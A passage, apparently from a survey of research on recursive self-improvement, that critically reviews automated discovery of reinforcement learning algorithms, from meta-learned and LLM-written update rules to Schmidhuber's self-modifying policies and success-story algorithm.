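Every environment in the original work had a single learning agent. When an agent has a learning partner, its best action depends on what the partner has learned so far, so the task keeps changing. Luo and Li compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents. In a first test on three simple tasks, Disco103 had a lower average return than MAPPO in all 24 paired runs.

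A team's score can be misleading, because it may rise while one member learns nothing. To separate the two learners' contributions, Luo and Li saved both the agent and its partner before and after training, then tested all four combinations. If J(agent, partner) is the average return of a combination, the team's gain splits into three parts:

J(new, new) − J(old, old) = agent's part + partner's part + joint part

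- The agent's part is J(new, old) − J(old, old), the gain from replacing only the agent.
- The partner's part is J(old, new) − J(old, old).
- The joint part is whatever remains, and comes from the two having learned to fit each other.

For example, suppose a team's score rises from 0 to 10. If the new agent scores 1 with the old partner, and the old agent scores 6 with the new partner, the joint part is the remaining 3 points. The agent's own improvement accounts for 1 point, a tenth of the team's gain.

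In a navigation task, two simulated robots each had to reach a goal. After a short training run, the Disco103 team's return had risen by 1.066. The agent's own part, measured with an untrained partner, was −0.119, so the partner's part and the joint part together contributed 1.185. Because pairing an agent with an untrained partner is an unusual test, Luo and Li also tried it with ten unfamiliar partners. Its return changed by −0.036, which is within the margin of error of zero. MAPPO agents gained about 1.0 with new partners, so it was possible in this task to learn skills that help with unfamiliar partners.

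With more training, Disco103 caught up with MAPPO on return. After about a million steps, eight times the usual short run, its agents had a return gain of 1.38 with unfamiliar partners, against 1.25 for MAPPO. But they finished the task much less often. Both robots were at their goals at the same time in 46% of episodes with these partners, compared with 95% for MAPPO. The return includes credit for getting close to the goals, and Disco103's agents seem to have got close without finishing more often.

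Longer training also weakens the case for what Luo and Li present as a law about feedback between learners. In their flocking task, one robot shelters another from the wind. They compared partners that learned from the shared task with partners that learned in a separate copy of it. In short runs with the standard physics, using the separate copy lowered Disco103's average return during training from 0.31 to −0.44, while MAPPO's stayed at about 0.45. Disco103's return fell further when the sheltering effect was stronger. But after a million steps, Disco103's final return was 1.21 with shared learning and 1.23 with separate learning, based on five runs each. Separate learning apparently delayed Disco103's progress without lowering its final return.

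### Unfamiliar partners in the kitchen

The most striking result comes from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and score by delivering soup. Luo and Li trained agents for about 262,000 steps and then paired them with ten unfamiliar partners: four trained by reinforcement learning, four trained to imitate recorded play, and two that followed competent hand-written scripts.

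| | With its own partner | With unfamiliar partners, before training | With unfamiliar partners, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disco103 | 2.8 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| MAPPO | 18.5 | 12.8 | 3.0 |

Luo and Li emphasise that Disco103 scored over three times as much as MAPPO with unfamiliar partners. They argue that MAPPO teams settle into rigid routines, while the discovered rule keeps agents flexible. The collision figures fit their claim about MAPPO. Its agents and their unfamiliar partners spent 28% of the time bumping into or blocking each other, compared with 13% for Disco103.

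The second half is doubtful, because both algorithms left their agents worse with strangers than before training. An untrained agent can score 13 because the scripted partners do the work. A scripted partner earned about 64 beside an untrained agent, enough to account for nearly all of the average over ten partners. After training, this score fell to 47 with Disco103 agents and 11 with MAPPO agents, so training mostly taught the agents to obstruct their partners.

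Disco103 agents did less harm, but they had also learned much less. Even with their own partners, they delivered a soup in only 9% of episodes, compared with 47% for MAPPO agents. An agent that has barely learned a routine is less able to impose it on other partners. Showing that the rule itself keeps agents flexible would require comparing Disco103 and MAPPO agents that perform equally well with their own partners.

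### Further meta-training

Luo and Li continued the meta-gradient search, starting from Disco103, in tasks with two learners. They produced 24 adapted rules, half with partners that learned from the shared task and half with partners that learned separately. They then trained new agents with each adapted rule and with the original.

None of the adapted rules clearly improved average returns with unfamiliar partners. In navigation, when the new agents' partners learned from the shared task, agents gained 0.100 with the original rule, and 0.039 and 0.011 with the two kinds of adapted rule. The 0.011 gain is too far below the original rule's to attribute to chance. In Overcooked, the corresponding differences were all within the margin of error. Luo and Li highlight a gain of 1.39 with scripted partners for one kind of adapted rule, but the original rule gained 2.38 under the same conditions.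 The figure for the original rule is much more uncertain.

These searches were brief, and the outer loop looked only four steps ahead, compared with 20 updates in the original search, which would worsen short-horizon bias. Luo and Li then adapted another 48 copies of the rule in a larger effort, resetting the agents several times so that each copy had to train new agents as well as more experienced ones. All 48 copies changed, by a few thousandths per meta-parameter on average.

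Luo and Li describe this as a substantial reorganisation of the rule, but they give no scores for agents trained with any of the 48 copies. The distance the meta-parameters moved doesn't show whether the rule improved, since adding random noise would move them too. Even with better scores, the process would not have been recursive, because the outer loop stayed the same.

### Random networks as training worlds

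The original searches relied on games that people had designed, and the supply of those is limited. Gaspard asked whether random neural networks could take their place. The resulting system, GREMLIN, creates games that work as follows:

1. The state of the game is a list of 32 numbers between −1 and 1. The agent sees these numbers and the time remaining, then picks one of four actions.
2. A random network takes in the state and the action and proposes a new state. The game moves part or all of the way towards it.
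3. A second random network names a preferred action for each state. Choosing any other action costs 0.5.
4. A third random network scores the new state, which adds between −0.5 and 0.5 to the reward.

Each episode lasts 128 steps. Gaspard included the preferred action to give agents a signal at every step, so that a small search would have something to learn from.

Many random games are useless for this purpose because a simple strategy, such as always choosing the same action, works as well as anything an agent could learn. Gaspard therefore used a variant of DQN to train two agents on each candidate game, and kept the game only if both agents did clearly better than repeating the best single action or the best sequence of actions. From the first 48 games that passed, Gaspard picked 16, half of them because the agents' advantage was large.

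The search then followed DiscoRL's procedure with 32 agents at a time. It took about 616 GPU hours and used 225 million steps of experience, roughly 1/150 of the amount used to discover Disco57. Gaspard froze the finished rule and tested it on 26 games: the 16 from the search, four other generated games that had passed the same screening, and the six human-designed games.

On all 26, new agents did better with GREMLIN's rule than with the random rule the search started from. On the four new generated games, the rule closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. The rule therefore worked beyond its 16 training games, though the new games came from the same generator.

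GREMLIN's rule did worse than DQN on all six human-designed games and worse than Disco103 on all but Breakout. Its results were also erratic. In Space Invaders, three of the five agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN's average of 297, but the other two scored 19 and 34, far below agents that used the untrained rule. In Acrobot, agents had achieved almost nothing after 500,000 steps, but four of the five could reach the goal by 4 million.

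So randomly generated experience can turn a random rule into one that works, even on games of a very different kind. This is encouraging for the idea of training on an unlimited supply of worlds, but GREMLIN ran only one search, on 16 fixed games, so it doesn't show whether more games would have led to a better rule. The gap to DQN could come from too few games, too little training or the wrong kind of game.

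The kind of training game may be the problem. GREMLIN's generated worlds all have short episodes and frequent rewards, no matter how many are produced. In Acrobot, an agent receives a penalty at every step until it has built up enough momentum to reach the goal. A search is unlikely to select for rules that handle such delays well if its training games rarely contain them. Earlier work on Learned Policy Gradient also suggests that the kind of game matters, since five hand-made grid worlds produced better rules than 64 random ones.

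The screening is another limit because it discards any game on which the DQN variant fails to beat simple habits, including games that a better algorithm could learn. GROOVE had the same weakness with A2C. If a discovered rule did the screening instead, the set of usable games could grow as the rule improved, but Gaspard screened the games only once, before the search began. As a more modest next step, Gaspard proposes running two searches of equal length, one that reuses the same games and one that keeps receiving new ones.

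## Language models that write reinforcement learning algorithms as code

The searches described so far adjusted the numbers inside a neural network that people had designed. Researchers have also had large language models write the learning algorithm as an ordinary program. This approach takes far fewer trials and produces readable code, but it usually works well only when the search starts from a good hand-written algorithm.

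### The search loop

A typical search repeats these steps:

1. A prompt shows the language model some existing algorithms as code, with their scores, and asks for a better one.
2. The model writes a new version.
3. Automatic tests check that the code runs. If it doesn't, the model receives the error message and tries again.
4. New agents train with the algorithm, and their results become its score.
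5. The program and its score go into the next prompt, or into a population of programs that later prompts draw on.

Searches that keep a population of programs borrow from evolution. High-scoring programs are more likely to become parents, and the language model either rewrites part of one parent or combines parts of two. Older searches of this kind made random edits, which usually break a training program, so they wasted most of their trials. A language model's edits are much more likely to make sense and to produce a program that runs.

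Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, gave an early example. They wanted a better way to train chat models on human preferences, a task closely related to reinforcement learning. The training data consists of pairs of answers, with a note of which one a person preferred. Let x measure how far training has shifted the model from the rejected answer towards the preferred one. A popular hand-written method, Direct Preference Optimisation, minimises log(1 + e^−x). GPT-4 proposed about 100 alternatives, including one that the team named DiscoPOP:

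(1 − w) × log(1 + e^−x) + w × e^−x

The weight w is close to 0 when the model has moved towards the rejected answer and close to 1 when it has clearly moved towards the preferred one. DiscoPOP therefore blends two familiar losses, the logistic and the exponential, and changes the blend as the model learns.

On a held-out test, models trained with DiscoPOP beat GPT-4's answers 13.2% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the hand-written Direct Preference Optimisation. Each figure has a standard error of about one point, so luck could explain much of the lead. Lu and colleagues also chose DiscoPOP after seeing how all the leading candidates did on held-out tasks, which slightly inflates its results there. The loss function that scored highest during the search won only 10.7% of the time on the same test, less than Direct Preference Optimisation.

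The three main kinds of search compare as follows.

| | Meta-gradients | Evolution strategies | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Disco57 | Learned Policy Optimisation | DiscoPOP |
| Trials | 128 agents at a time, learning while the rule changes | About 21,500 complete training runs | About 100 complete training runs |
| Result | A network with 754,778 parameters | A network with 1,152 weights | A few lines of code |
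| Starting point | A random network | PPO's penalty | Known losses, plus whatever the model had read |

The last row helps explain the small number of trials. GPT-4 had learned from papers and code that took people decades of experiments to produce, and the count of 100 doesn't include those experiments.

### Why the starting point matters

In their 2025 comparison of search methods, Goldie and colleagues tested language models directly against the alternatives. They used five approaches:

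- *Black-box learning* trains a neural network with evolution strategies or, for Learned Policy Gradient, meta-gradients.
- *Same-size distillation* trains a second network to imitate the first one's outputs.
- *Smaller distillation* does the same with layers half as wide.
- *Symbolic distillation* looks for a formula that matches the first network's outputs.
- *Language-model proposal* uses DiscoPOP's loop, with OpenAI's o3-mini writing the code.

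They applied these to Learned Policy Optimisation, Learned Policy Gradient and OPEN, and to a simpler optimiser that sees only each parameter, its slope and running averages of past slopes. Most searches used either the Ant robot or four MinAtar games. They then tested the results on tasks not used in the searches, such as other simulated robots and Craftax-Classic.

| What the language model had to write | Starting point | Result compared with the other approaches |
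|---|---|---|
| PPO's penalty on policy changes | PPO | Worst on the training tasks, best on new ones |
| Simple optimiser | Plain gradient descent | Best on both |
| OPEN without memory | Plain gradient descent | Failed on both |
| OPEN with memory | Adam | Better than the evolved optimiser on new tasks |
| Learned Policy Gradient | None available | Not tried |

The language model did well on new tasks partly because it changed existing algorithms very little. Its penalties closely resembled PPO's, which people had already shown to work on many tasks. Its best version of OPEN with memory appeared early in the search and was nearly the same as Adam. Its later attempts to use more of OPEN's inputs did much worse. In OPEN without memory, many proposals didn't run, although the prompt described every input.

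Learned Policy Gradient shows the limits of this approach most clearly. Its agents make predictions with no preset meaning, and no hand-written algorithm of that form exists to put in the first prompt. A meta-gradient search can instead start from random numbers and find a use for these predictions.

None of the alternatives was best in every case either. The evolved version of the simple optimiser failed to learn on Ant, and distillation couldn't fix this. Same-size distillation sometimes improved transfer and needed no further training runs with agents, but it worked badly on OPEN with memory. Symbolic distillation worked poorly with more than a few inputs, and two of its optimisers produced invalid numbers on new tasks.

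Language models needed tens of trials, while the symbolic search that found the optimiser Lion evaluated 30,000 programs in a single run. The code that language models wrote also ran faster than a neural network. Goldie and colleagues therefore recommend language models when an algorithm has a few easily understood inputs and a good starting point exists, and black-box learning when it has many inputs.

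The comparison has two weaknesses. Each search ran only once, and the language model's algorithms used settings that the team had tuned for the starting algorithm on every task, including those meant to be unfamiliar. This tuning gave them an advantage on the unfamiliar tasks over a network such as OPEN, which has no learning rate to tune.

o3-mini is also an old and fairly small model by 2026 standards, and a stronger one might handle OPEN's inputs. Newer studies use stronger models but mostly compare the results with hand-written algorithms or compare language models with each other. They don't settle whether black-box learning still has the advantage on complicated update rules.

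*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) had a language model revise PPO, DQN and SAC (an actor-critic algorithm for continuous control). The model could change five parts of each program: how the agent processes observations, its learning targets, its value loss, its policy objective, and its rewards for exploration. The search first changed one part at a time, favouring parts where earlier changes had helped, then allowed changes to several at once. After each round of this second phase, it added short notes to the next prompt on what had worked.

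The revised algorithms improved on the originals in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with median gains of 40% for SAC, 84% for PPO and 32% for DQN. But these searches began with the team's own basic versions. When Li and colleagues started from strong open-source versions of SAC on nine of the same tasks, the median gain fell to 2.6%.

On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the gain from the search depended on the implementation of SAC it started with. The search raised the score of the team's own version from 5,094 to 9,054, which was still below the 11,002 that the open-source version scored before any search. It raised the open-source version's score only to 11,065.

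Some gains also depend on luck. In a task where a robot arm has to pick up an object and place it somewhere, the basic SAC scored about 7. The evolved program averaged 965, or 141 times as much, but its three runs scored 3, 2,887 and 4. Li and colleagues published scores from the same runs they used to choose the best of five finalists, so the scores will tend to be too high. This bias matters little for a gain of 84% but could account for much of a gain of 2.6%.

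The most useful part of RLDiscover may be how it saves compute. It trains one agent for 50,000 steps with each new program, then two agents for 200,000 steps with the promising ones, and three agents for a million steps with the finalists. This reduced the estimated time for 230 candidates from 1,330 GPU-hours to 87.

### Ruling out the standard ideas

A language model trained on text about PPO will tend to write something like PPO. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this by banning the field's main mechanisms. In the opening prompt, they asked for a completely new algorithm without bootstrapping, Q-learning, policy gradients or an actor-critic structure. There they also ruled out evolutionary optimisation, imitation learning and cross-entropy methods (which sample many options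 and concentrate on the best). In later prompts, they repeated the main bans and told the model not to use advantages or value estimates under any name.

The language model wrote the whole training rule, including any extra networks. The policy network, the Adam optimizer and the amount of experience stayed the same, so a rule couldn't score higher by using a bigger policy network. The search kept several separate populations and ran for ten generations, each adding 24 new rules per population. About two thirds of the time, the model rewrote one component of an existing rule, and otherwise it combined two rules. To avoid combining near-copies, the search favoured pairs with different code.

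Each rule trained five agents on each of five tasks, or 6,000 training runs per population over the whole search. One generation took about 30 hours on four A100 graphics cards. Language models may need fewer trials than other methods, but each trial still requires training agents from scratch.

The choice of language model made a large difference. On a fitness scale from 0 to 1, the best rules from two searches with GPT-5.2 scored 0.65 to 0.69. The best rules from Claude 4.5 Opus scored only 0.37 to 0.47, and Sygkounas and colleagues didn't test them further.

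The two winning rules both learn to predict what will happen and use the predictions to plan. CG-FPD works as follows:

1. It trains networks to predict the next situation, the reward and whether the episode will end.
2. It proposes many short sequences of actions close to what the current policy would do.
3. It imagines the outcome of each sequence and scores it.
4. It proposes more sequences similar to the best ones and scores those.
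5. It combines the first actions of the sequences, giving more weight to high scores, and trains the policy to choose the result.

The other rule, DF-CWP-CP, adjusts the policy by following the slope of the imagined score directly. It gives less weight to predictions estimated to be unreliable and favours actions that make a noticeable difference to the outcome. This gives the agent something to learn from when rewards are rare.

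Sygkounas and colleagues then tuned each rule's settings separately for each of ten tasks, five of which were new. The table leaves out two tasks on which every algorithm got the maximum score. The hand-written specialist is DQN on the first three tasks and SAC on the rest. Higher numbers are better.

| Task | In the search? | PPO | A2C | DQN or SAC | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
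| LunarLander | Yes | 247 | 247 | 250 | 241 | 261 |
| MountainCar | Yes | −128 | −134 | −148 | −106 | −109 |
| Acrobot | Yes | −64 | −214 | −62 | −91 | −79 |
| HalfCheetah | Yes | 1,579 | 796 | 4,989 | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Swimmer | No | 95 | 49 | 88 | 248 | 220 |
| Walker2d | No | 3,163 | 802 | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Reacher | No | −3.2 | −6.5 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.4 |
| Pusher | No | −25.5 | −32.4 | −25.5 | −27.2 | −39.9 |

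Both rules clearly beat the hand-written algorithms on Swimmer, which wasn't used in the search, but SAC was far ahead on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. These scores are the best from each training run. The evolved rules often got worse afterwards, so their results at the end of training might be less impressive.

The bans only partly worked. CG-FPD plans with a cross-entropy method (one of the paper's two expansions of the name is "Cross-Entropy Guided Fractal Plan Distillation") and trains a policy to copy the planner, which is a form of imitation learning. The prompt for rewriting rules didn't repeat the bans on these two methods, which may be why they appeared. Other researchers had already used learned models, planning and copying a planner. Sygkounas and colleagues concede that their rules recombine existing mechanisms and contain no fundamentally new form of update.

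They also tried restoring one of the banned ideas by giving CG-FPD a bootstrapped value estimate to evaluate the final state of each imagined sequence. Its results varied less from run to run, but its best score on LunarLander fell from 241 to 195, and it also did worse on MountainCar and Reacher, so the rule was not simply missing a value function.

### Code that fits its training tasks too well

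Programs can overfit, as networks can. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measured this in games with hidden information, such as poker. The study used AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search in which a language model (here Gemini 2.5 Pro) rewrites programs.

One of their targets was counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, a family of algorithms in which players improve by playing against each other repeatedly. At each decision, CFR keeps a running total of each action's *regret*, which is how much better that action would have done than the player's actual strategy. In the next round it plays actions in proportion to their positive regret. With regrets of 3, 1 and −2, it would choose the first action 75% of the time, the second 25% and the third never. The final strategy is an average over many rounds.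 The team scored this strategy by its *exploitability*, the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best reply. Exploitability is zero at an equilibrium.

The language model could rewrite how counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) adds up regrets, turns them into a strategy and averages the strategies. The search used four small games, and testing covered those and 14 others. On 15 of the 18 games, the best program, VAD-CFR, had lower exploitability than every hand-written algorithm in the comparison.

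VAD-CFR was also complicated, so the team removed its features one at a time. One feature the search had added tracked how much the regrets were fluctuating. It helped almost exclusively on the training games, which the search used for scoring. Without it, exploitability was typically about seven times as high on those games but only 7% higher on the test games.

The team kept three features that mattered everywhere. The simplified algorithm, WOP-CFR,

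- leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average, because early strategies are poor
- forgets negative regrets much faster than positive ones
- gives extra weight to the latest regrets, in anticipation of the next round.

The second feature multiplies old regrets by a number below 1 in every round. At round 100, this number is 0.999 for positive regrets and about 0.39 for negative ones. Three rounds at these rates leave a regret of 8 almost unchanged but shrink a regret of −8 to about −0.5. The algorithm can therefore soon choose an action that once looked bad if circumstances change.

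WOP-CFR had about 24% lower exploitability than VAD-CFR on the typical test game, despite doing much worse on the training games. But the team needed the test results to decide what to remove, since the training results alone favored keeping everything. The test games are therefore not a fully independent check on the improvement. The figure of 500 rounds may also be specific to this experiment, because every run lasted exactly 1,000.

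Li and colleagues did the same for another family of algorithms, PSRO, which builds a collection of strategies by repeatedly adding the best reply to a mixture of them. The evolved program was again among the top three on all 18 games, and a simpler version that people derived from it did slightly better on the test games. Li and colleagues see the language model as a source of proposals for researchers to test and simplify. Their results come from one run of each search and from games small enough to analyse exactly, so the results don't show that the method would work with deep neural networks.

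A fairer test keeps some environments or datasets hidden until the search is over. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoGen, which generates tasks with this kind of test. Each task specifies which parts of a program an agent may rewrite, which environments or datasets it may experiment on, and which are used in the final test. In one example, an agent writes a loss function and a network design for reinforcement learning while experimenting on the robot task Ant and the game Freeway. The final test uses a different robot task and the game Craftax. DiscoGen creates the test code only after the agent has finished.

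The generator covers 14 areas of machine learning and about 99 billion tasks. The tasks are less varied than that figure suggests, because it counts every possible combination. A domain with two rewritable parts and four datasets yields 900 tasks. Multi-agent reinforcement learning accounts for 98% of the total.

DiscoBench, a fixed selection of these tasks, tested three openly available models from 2025. The models received only an outline of each part they had to write. The table shows how often they produced working code, and their Elo ratings on the hidden tests. Elo is the rating system used in chess, where a higher number means more wins.

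| | Working code, one part to write | Working code, all parts to write | Elo on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithms | – | – | 1144 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 71% | 41% | 998 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 60% | 18% | 931 |
| Devstral2 | 55% | 39% | 928 |

On the hidden tests, DeepSeek's gap to the standard algorithms corresponds to winning about 30% of comparisons, down from about 36% on the environments and datasets it had experimented with, so some of its apparent progress didn't transfer. Devstral2's gap also widened, but GPT-OSS's didn't. Some programs failed completely because the agents had hard-coded details of the training data.

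Starting from working code helped a lot here too. On a smaller set of tasks, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 75% to 92% when it could start from the standard algorithms. The code it wrote then often stayed close to those algorithms.

DiscoGen can also be used to improve the agent that searches for algorithms. A second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, revised the DeepSeek agent's instructions 30 times, based on how well the agent's algorithms did on hidden tests. Revising them on 30 different tasks, instead of the same task, raised the agent's Elo on new tasks from 965 to 1067. In areas of machine learning left out of the revisions, its Elo rose from 983 to 1024, a difference within the margin of error.

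This is close to an improver gain, since the same model found better algorithms when given better instructions. However, the experiment compared two sets of revised instructions, so it doesn't show how much either improved on the original. Claude also stayed the same throughout, so nothing DeepSeek discovered made it better at revising instructions.

### How often agents change the learning algorithm

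*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets agents choose which parts of the code to rewrite, whereas DiscoGen specifies them. The agents' task is to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research projects, mostly methods for training or modifying language and image models. Two of the ten use reinforcement learning.

An agent had four hours with one B300 graphics card to read the code, change it and run experiments. The benchmark then discarded everything except the code, ran it from scratch for up to 12 hours, and scored the result with a test the agent couldn't access. A score of 0.1 means the new code did as well as the original, and 1.0 means a theoretically perfect result.

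Six systems, run at various levels of reasoning effort, made 290 attempts. The average score was 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, which means it closed about a sixth of the gap between the original and a perfect score. In 124 attempts, the code was worse than the original or failed to produce a usable model.

Chi and colleagues then had a language model classify what each submission had changed. Of the 263 with a recognisable change, 141 altered only how training ran, such as its length, the learning rate or which saved model to keep. The other 122, or 46%, changed how the model learned, for example by rewriting the loss or adding a new source of feedback. Of these 122, 21 changed the training data. Excluding those that changed only the data, between 38% and 46% of the 263 altered the learning algorithm in a narrower sense.

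Submissions that changed how the model learned scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Agents made such changes in 8% of submissions at the lowest level of reasoning effort and 64% at the highest, while the average score across all submissions rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

Agents that changed the learning algorithm did better, but the changes may not be the reason. Stronger systems made these changes more often and might have done better anyway. Agents with more reasoning effort also ran about four times as many experiments and were less likely to submit broken code. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't randomised. A stricter test would assign some agents to change the algorithm and restrict others to changing settings. The systems tested were from mid-2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

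The highest scores in one of the reinforcement learning tasks came from agents that abandoned reinforcement learning. A language model had to learn to solve puzzles over several moves, and with the original algorithm it solved 17% of them. Several agents reached 100% by generating puzzles, calculating the best move at every step, and training the model to copy those moves. This was a sensible approach to the task, but imitation learning is an old method, and it works here only because a program can calculate the right answers.

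### New algorithms or new combinations?

Most of the discovered programs combine parts that people already knew. DiscoPOP blends two standard losses, CG-FPD trains a policy to copy a planner, and WOP-CFR extends a hand-written algorithm that already treated positive and negative regrets differently. But nobody had published these particular combinations, and people also invent algorithms by combining existing ideas. WOP-CFR beat strong hand-written algorithms on most of the games in its tests.

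A language model's training data affects how much we can learn from a rediscovery. Learned Policy Optimisation started from PPO's penalty, but LPO-Zero, which had to learn its penalty from scratch, still learned something like PPO's clipping for negative advantages. The idea couldn't have come from PPO's penalty, so the result was some independent evidence that clipping is useful. In RLDiscover, 16 of the 17 programs evolved from the team's own SAC, and all five evolved from PPO, used a robust loss, which limits the influence of very large errors. Li and colleagues present this as separate searches converging on the same mechanism, but every search used a language model whose training data probably included many descriptions of robust losses. The programs' scores show that robust losses help, but the losses may have appeared so often just because the model tends to suggest them.

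Banning known methods doesn't solve this problem, because the ban would have to list every idea the model might borrow. A cleaner experiment would use a model whose training data ends before an important algorithm appeared, and test whether the search finds it.

DiscoRL came to predict future entropy without being programmed to, and it provided no explanation. A language model explains its proposals in words, which makes them easier to check, but it may also favour ideas that already have a name.

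For recursive improvement, where an idea came from matters less than how it is used afterward. Chi and colleagues argue that if AI progress is to compound, most of the compounding must come from better learning algorithms. Hardware eventually limits how fast software can run, and the supply of human text is finite, but every later training run can use a better algorithm, including the run that produces the next agent. Gains can therefore be passed on, but compounding also requires the next agent to be better at finding further gains.

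The searches here don't test recursive improvement, because each program goes into the next prompt while the language model that writes the programs stays the same. DiscoPOP came closest to a loop, since it used a language model to look for ways to train language models. But GPT-4 proposed the losses, and the team used them to train a much smaller model. Closing the loop would mean training the next proposer with the discovered loss, then comparing the old and new proposers in a swap test. A higher win rate on chat questions wouldn't be enough evidence, because a model can give answers that people prefer without being any better at inventing losses.

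## Schmidhuber's self-modifying policies and the Gödel machine

In the searches described so far, people design an outer loop, which stays the same while it improves something else. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist now at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, has worked since the 1980s on systems in which the learning procedure also changes itself. In principle these systems come closer to recursive improvement than DiscoRL does, but the experiments with them have been small.

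### Programs that evolve programs

Schmidhuber's diploma thesis, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning* (1987), builds on genetic programming, which evolves programs by altering and recombining them at random. Normally a person writes the procedure that alters the programs. Schmidhuber used genetic programming to evolve that procedure too, then the procedure that alters it, and so on. The thesis also proposed a self-referential language for learning from rewards. Schmidhuber conceded that the few results with this language included no concrete case of self-reference, and that the computers of the time were too weak to make one likely.

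In a technical note, *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026), Schmidhuber claims that the thesis contained the first concrete algorithms for recursive self-improvement. He credits I. J. Good and the mathematician Richard Bellman with earlier but informal ideas. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) has a different emphasis, starting with Good and crediting the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term. Schmidhuber's claim to the first algorithm also depends on whether EURISKO counts. This earlier program by Douglas Lenat, which appears among the thesis's keywords, modified its own methods too, but Schmidhuber sets it apart because it needed occasional human help. Schmidhuber also has a stake in the subject, having joined Sakana AI's recursive self-improvement lab in the month the note appeared, according to the company's *The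 Next Frontier* (2026).

### A policy that edits itself

In the 1990s, Schmidhuber turned the idea into a working reinforcement learning system. He first described it in a technical report, later revised as *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1995). *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) gives the fullest account. It uses "policy" to mean everything about the learner that can change, including how it learns.

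Their *self-modifying policy* is a table that gives the probability of the learner executing each possible instruction at each position in a program. Most instructions do arithmetic, move data or act in the environment. Another, IncProb, makes a chosen instruction more likely at a chosen position. IncProb is itself an instruction in the table, so an edit can make later edits more frequent or direct them to other parts of the table.

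Most of these edits are useless or harmful, especially at first, when the table is random. The *success-story algorithm* decides which to keep. Before each edit, the learner saves the old values so that it can restore them. At occasional checkpoints, the algorithm calculates the average reward per unit of time since each surviving edit, and requires that

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < [R(t) − R(t₂)]/(t − t₂) < …

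where R(t) is the total reward up to the present time t, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the times of the surviving edits, oldest first. Each edit must therefore have a better record than every surviving edit before it, and the oldest must beat the learner's average over its whole life. If the newest edit fails, the algorithm undoes it and checks the one before.

For example, suppose a learner makes one edit right after each of three checkpoints, at times 100, 200 and 300.

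| Time | Total reward | Rate since start | Rate since A | Rate since B | Rate since C | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | – | – | – | Learner makes edit A |
| 200 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | – | – | A stays; learner makes edit B |
| 300 | 45 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.15 | – | Algorithm undoes B; A stays; learner makes edit C |
| 400 | 75 | 0.19 | 0.22 | – | 0.30 | A and C stay |

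Edit B fails at time 300 because the learner has collected an average reward of 0.15 per step since making it, less than the 0.175 per step since edit A. The learner returns to the policy it had before B and tries edit C instead.

A's record deliberately includes all the reward collected after C, because A deserves some of the credit if it made C easier to find. The time the learner spends computing also counts, so a slow way of learning has to bring in enough extra reward to make up for the time it takes.

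The weakness is that each edit gets only one trial. If rewards rise because the environment has become easier, the algorithm credits the latest edit. A useless edit can also stay in place because later edits are good. Suppose edit A did nothing and survived its first check by luck. Once edit C succeeds, the algorithm does not look further back, and it will reconsider A only if C later fails.

### What the experiments achieved

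One experiment tested the success-story algorithm with a simpler learner that couldn't edit its own learning method. The learner searched for short programs to guide an agent through a maze, and after each success it made the instructions in the winning program more likely. The maze had seven goals, and the agent had to find the first four, then five, six and all seven. The table shows the total steps the agent needed, in millions.

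| | Probabilities reset when a goal was added | Probabilities carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Without the success-story algorithm | 1.67 | 1.82 |
| With the success-story algorithm | 1.05 | 0.87 |

Keeping what the learner had picked up from easier goals helped when the algorithm was used, but made the learner slower overall without it. When the probabilities carried over, only 63 changes were still in force at the end with the algorithm, compared with 996 without it. Earlier experience seems to have become useful because the learner could forget habits that no longer helped.

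The self-modifying policy had to solve five arithmetic problems, from x + y up to (x + y − z)⁸. It received a reward only when its answer was almost exactly right, and the problems got harder as its reward rate rose. After about 100 million trials, it solved the hardest problem almost perfectly. Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials, a billion times as many. About 200 of the policy's roughly 500,000 edits to itself survived.

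The billion-fold figure exaggerates how much self-modification contributed, because random search had to solve the hardest problem from scratch, while the learner worked up to it through a sequence of problems. The last three problems in that sequence each need just one more multiplication than the one before. A fairer comparison would give the same sequence to a learner with a fixed editing method.

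In a larger test, two agents shared a world with obstacles, keys and locked doors. One agent had to fetch a key and open a door for the other, which then had to find a second key and open the way to the goal. Several versions of Q-learning failed. The self-modifying agents at first reached the goal about once every 300,000 cycles. After 130,000 trials they needed a sixtieth of that time, averaged over four runs.

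These are clear capability gains, but the evidence for an improver gain is weaker. In the arithmetic experiment, the policy did change how it edited itself, with IncProb becoming much more frequent soon after the start and rarer once little was left to learn. But editing more often isn't necessarily editing better, and the paper doesn't compare the learner's early and late editing habits from the same starting point, as a swap test would.

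The success-story algorithm also never changes. The learner can change which edits it proposes and, in the general design, how long it waits between checkpoints, but it cannot change the test an edit must pass.

### The Gödel machine

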